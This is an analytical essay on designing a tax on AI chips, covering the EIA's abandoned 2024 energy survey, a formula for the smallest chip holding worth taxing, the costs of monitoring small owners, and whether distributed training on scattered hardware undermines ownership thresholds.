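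The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and its member Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on February 22. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes their complaint about "contrived and self-inflicted urgency, and invasive government data collection." They said that revealing proprietary information would harm them irreparably, according to Earthjustice's *Texas Bitcoin Miners Don't Have to Report Energy Usage*. Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024) reports that the council's president, Lee Bratcher, objected that the government was demanding sensitive information under threat of criminal penalties and promising to publish it.

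The two sides also disagreed about how long the form would take. The EIA had estimated half an hour, while Riot said it had already spent more than 40 hours on it. Riot was suing, so it had a reason to overstate its hours, but even a tenth of its figure would be eight times the EIA's estimate.

A federal judge delayed the deadline, and the EIA suspended the survey (Rowe 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The EIA settled on March 1. It withdrew the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received, and said it would publish a new proposal with 60 days for comments (Utility Dive 2024). No court made a final ruling on whether the government could require the information, and the settlement left the EIA free to try again through the normal procedure.

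The normal procedure has been slow. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington State and the northern Virginia area, and asked 196 companies to report on at least one site each. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that these studies covered only a fraction of the country's data centers, and published a reply in which the EIA said it planned a mandatory survey.

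On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027 and include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. A tax that defined data centers the same way would be harder to avoid by splitting a site on paper.

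Virginia's electricity tax and Salinas's federal bill also use the 1-megawatt threshold. If the same 1,400 respondents paid the $1.76 billion a year that Salinas expects the bill to raise, they would owe an average of nearly $1.3 million each. Even if each spent $50,000 on compliance, the total would be $70 million, or 4% of the revenue.

A tax authority could answer one of the miners' objections more easily than the EIA could, because federal law makes tax returns confidential. It would still need a statute that clearly requires the information and a realistic estimate of how many hours compliance would take.

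### The smallest owner worth taxing

*The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a rule for how large a business should be before it has to register for a value-added tax (VAT). The same reasoning applies to a tax on chips. If the tax is t dollars per chip each year, taxing an owner of H chips moves tH dollars a year from the owner to the government.

The transfer is useful only if a dollar is worth more to the public than to the owner. It may be worth more because the government can spend it on something valuable or use it to cut another tax that discourages work. Let d be the value of a dollar of public revenue. The public then gains dtH and the owner loses tH, for a net gain of (d − 1)tH.

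The owner also spends C on compliance, and the authority spends A. The authority's spending counts d times because it uses up public money. Taxing the owner is therefore worthwhile when

(d − 1)tH > dA + C, that is, when H > (dA + C) / ((d − 1)t).

If d is 1.3, A is $2,000, C is $10,000 and t is $500, the costs come to $12,600 and each chip contributes $150, so the threshold is 84 chips. All four numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the threshold a great deal.

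| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 84 chips |
| A public dollar is worth $1.10 | 244 chips |
| A public dollar is worth $2 | 28 chips |
| The tax is $88 per chip, as under Salinas's bill at full load | About 480 chips |
| The tax is $2,000 per chip | 21 chips |
| A short online form cuts A to $200 and C to $1,000 | About 8 chips |
| New metering raises C to $50,000 | About 350 chips |

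Crawford, Keen and Smith applied the rule to Britain's VAT, assuming, as in the chip example, that the authority's cost was a fifth of the business's. They calculated a threshold of about £71,000 in annual sales if a public pound was worth £1.20, and £16,000 if it was worth £2. The actual threshold was £61,000. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, stresses that any threshold involves value judgments. The value of d, for instance, depends partly on how useful someone thinks government spending is.

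Creedy also works out the threshold for an authority that considers only its own budget. Such an authority would tax anyone whose payment exceeds the authority's costs, which in the chip example means anyone with more than four chips. An owner with eight chips would pay $4,000 and cost the authority $2,000, leaving it with a gain of $2,000. But the owner would also spend $10,000 on compliance, and taxing this owner would produce a net loss of $11,400 when everyone's costs are counted.

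Gaming cards strengthen the case for exempting small owners. At Loudoun County's rate, the owner of a $2,000 card would owe an average of $25 a year over five years. Even with the short online form, the tax would be worth collecting only from people who own more than 168 of these cards.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that compliance costs are the same for every owner. This is a reasonable approximation for setting up records, but someone with eight chips would probably spend less than $10,000, which would lower the threshold. Small owners would still pay proportionally more. In *On the Threshold*, Satterthwaite gives the example of a $500 fixed cost, which is 5% of revenue for a business earning $10,000 a year and 0.05% for one earning $1 million.

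Keen and Mintz also built a fuller model in which businesses may stay small to avoid the tax. According to Satterthwaite, their simulations with Canadian data produced a threshold of about $101,500 at a tax rate of 15%, while the actual Canadian threshold was $30,000. In the more realistic simulations, which had many small firms and few large ones, more than half of all businesses were exempt. In all but one of the simulations, however, businesses above the threshold produced over 90% of the country's output. *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat* (Brashares, Knittel and colleagues, 2014) recommends a threshold of $200,000 for a 10% VAT in the United States.

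The simple rule also assumes that everyone above the threshold declares honestly. *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (Kanbur and Keen, 2014) considers three other responses: some businesses shrink to just below the threshold, some disappear from the tax system, and others register but declare only part of what they earn. Kanbur and Keen find that evasion generally justifies a higher threshold. For example, if owners declare only 60% of their chips, taxing them costs as much as before but raises 60% of the money, so the threshold rises from 84 chips to 140.

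This result complicates the argument for strict enforcement against small owners. The harder it is to make them declare their chips, the weaker the case for taxing them at all, unless better enforcement is cheap.

### Does a hardware tax require intrusive monitoring?

One argument for intrusive monitoring starts from the claim that a hardware tax must reach small holdings to be effective. Small holdings can't be detected from outside, so only registration, reporting built into the chips, or inspection can find them. By this argument, anyone who wants the tax has to accept intrusive monitoring.

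If the tax is meant to raise revenue, it doesn't have to reach small holdings, because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Outside the share attributed to China, about 3.4 million of them belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If all 3.4 million were in holdings below the threshold, exempting them would reduce the number of taxable chips by 17%. The actual reduction would be smaller, since some of these companies must own thousands of chips.

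Taxing all of these owners could easily cost more than it raised. If they had 20 chips each on average, there would be about 170,000 of them. At $500 per chip, they would owe $1.7 billion a year, while they and the authorities would spend about $2 billion on compliance and collection. A short online form would cut that cost to about $200 million, but it wouldn't help the authorities find owners who don't fill it in.

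Small holdings are largely undetectable from outside. Satellites, aircraft and power records all fail to detect holdings of about 100 chips, but a seller's records can still show them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that new chips can be tracked from the factory however small the holdings are, although small quantities are easier to steal in transit. Covering smaller holdings takes more work because there are more sites to track. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts worldwide, 8 to 90 times the number above 10 megawatts.

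The next step in the argument, that taxing small holdings would require intrusive monitoring, is the weakest. Registering a chip at purchase is no more intrusive than registering a car, and far less intrusive than a home inspection. The argument also omits a tax collected at the first sale, which would cover a chip kept in a basement even if the authority never learned who owned it.

The argument is much stronger for a tax on use, because a seller's invoice can't show how much a self-hosting firm uses its chips. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold from their token tax, but that doesn't work well for companies that host their own models. A law firm that runs a model for its own lawyers earns nothing from selling AI, so it would be exempt however many chips it had. If the threshold counted total revenue instead, whether the firm paid would depend on its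 legal fees. A threshold based on the number of chips would make more sense.

Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that a token tax would be a "bureaucratic nightmare." They accept that the costs would be significant but expect them to be small compared with the revenue that governments could lose to automation. Even if they are right about the tax as a whole, extending it may not always be worthwhile, because a tax that raises billions from large companies could still lose money on every small self-hosting firm it covers.

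### If the aim is to slow AI development

A tax meant to slow AI development has a reason to cover chips that aren't worth taxing for revenue. Suppose that covering a chip prevents b dollars of harm a year. The rule becomes

H > (dA + C) / ((d − 1)t + b).

With the original numbers and b at $1,000, the threshold falls from 84 chips to 11. With b at $5,000, it is worth taxing someone with three chips. But nobody knows the value of b, and it can't be the same for every chip. On this view, eight chips in a garage are harmless unless they are part of something much larger.

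The threshold also depends on which models the tax is meant to affect. At 40% of their maximum speed, 84 H100s perform about 2.9 × 10^21 operations a day. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 84 chips would take about 11 months to reach the lowest limit and more than 940 years to reach the highest. Owners of 84 chips therefore hardly matter to a government worried only about the largest models. But the strictest of these proposals would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

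Koopmanschap and Barten expect such limits to fall, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in less than seven years to cover the same abilities. Many more owners would then be above the limit, and enforcement would cost more.

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a tax on computing would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI development worldwide. It also predicts that higher costs would discourage smaller firms most. Exempting small chip owners would only partly help those firms, because many rent chips from cloud companies that would pass on the tax. Closer monitoring of small American owners would not stop relocation, since a developer can avoid the tax by renting a large data center in another country.

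### Training on scattered hardware

A threshold works best if serious AI development needs many chips in one place. Training a large model usually does, because each chip processes different data and all the chips must combine their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, one full set of updates is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes less than half a second over a 400-gigabit-per-second data center link, but more than two hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

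Newer methods have each group of chips train alone for perhaps a few hundred steps before it exchanges results with the others, and they can also compress the updates. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used such methods to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, a small fraction of even the lowest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list. It shows that the chips used to train a model don't all have to be in one building, though it doesn't prove that scattered chips could train a leading model.

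How much spreading chips across small sites matters for a tax depends on who owns the chips. A company with 8,000 chips in 100 places would have only 80 in each, below the example threshold of 84. If the threshold applies to all the chips a company owns, the company still owes tax on all 8,000, which comes to $4 million a year at $500 per chip. To avoid the tax, it would have to lie about how many chips it owns or hide behind separate companies. The tax authority could look for either kind of evasion in invoices and ownership records, without searching the buildings.

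If 100 independent owners, each under the tax threshold, lend their chips to one training run, none of them owes tax, and monitoring them more closely wouldn't raise any. The legislature could instead tax whoever organizes the run, based on the total computing used, and require the organizer to keep records of who contributed. This would work for a company that wants to sell the finished model, but it would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous group that gives its model away.

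In 2020, volunteers lent hundreds of thousands of home computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. Together these computers performed more than 10^18 operations a second, nominally the capacity of about 1,000 H100s, although the H100's figure is for less precise arithmetic. Unlike most AI training, the project's work could be divided into pieces that needed little communication. A similar AI project would also be easy to notice, because it would have to recruit in public as Folding@home did.

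Using gaming cards would scatter the hardware further. Based on the IAPS estimates of price and performance, 25,000 to 50,000 high-end gaming cards would match the theoretical speed of 10,000 H100s. Home internet connections and the cards' smaller memories would raise the number needed for training.

Monitoring could rule out such a project only if it covered every home with a suitable card. If the United States had 30 million such homes, and monitoring each one cost the household and the authority a combined $100 a year, the total cost would be $3 billion a year. That is four times what a tax of $25 per card would raise.
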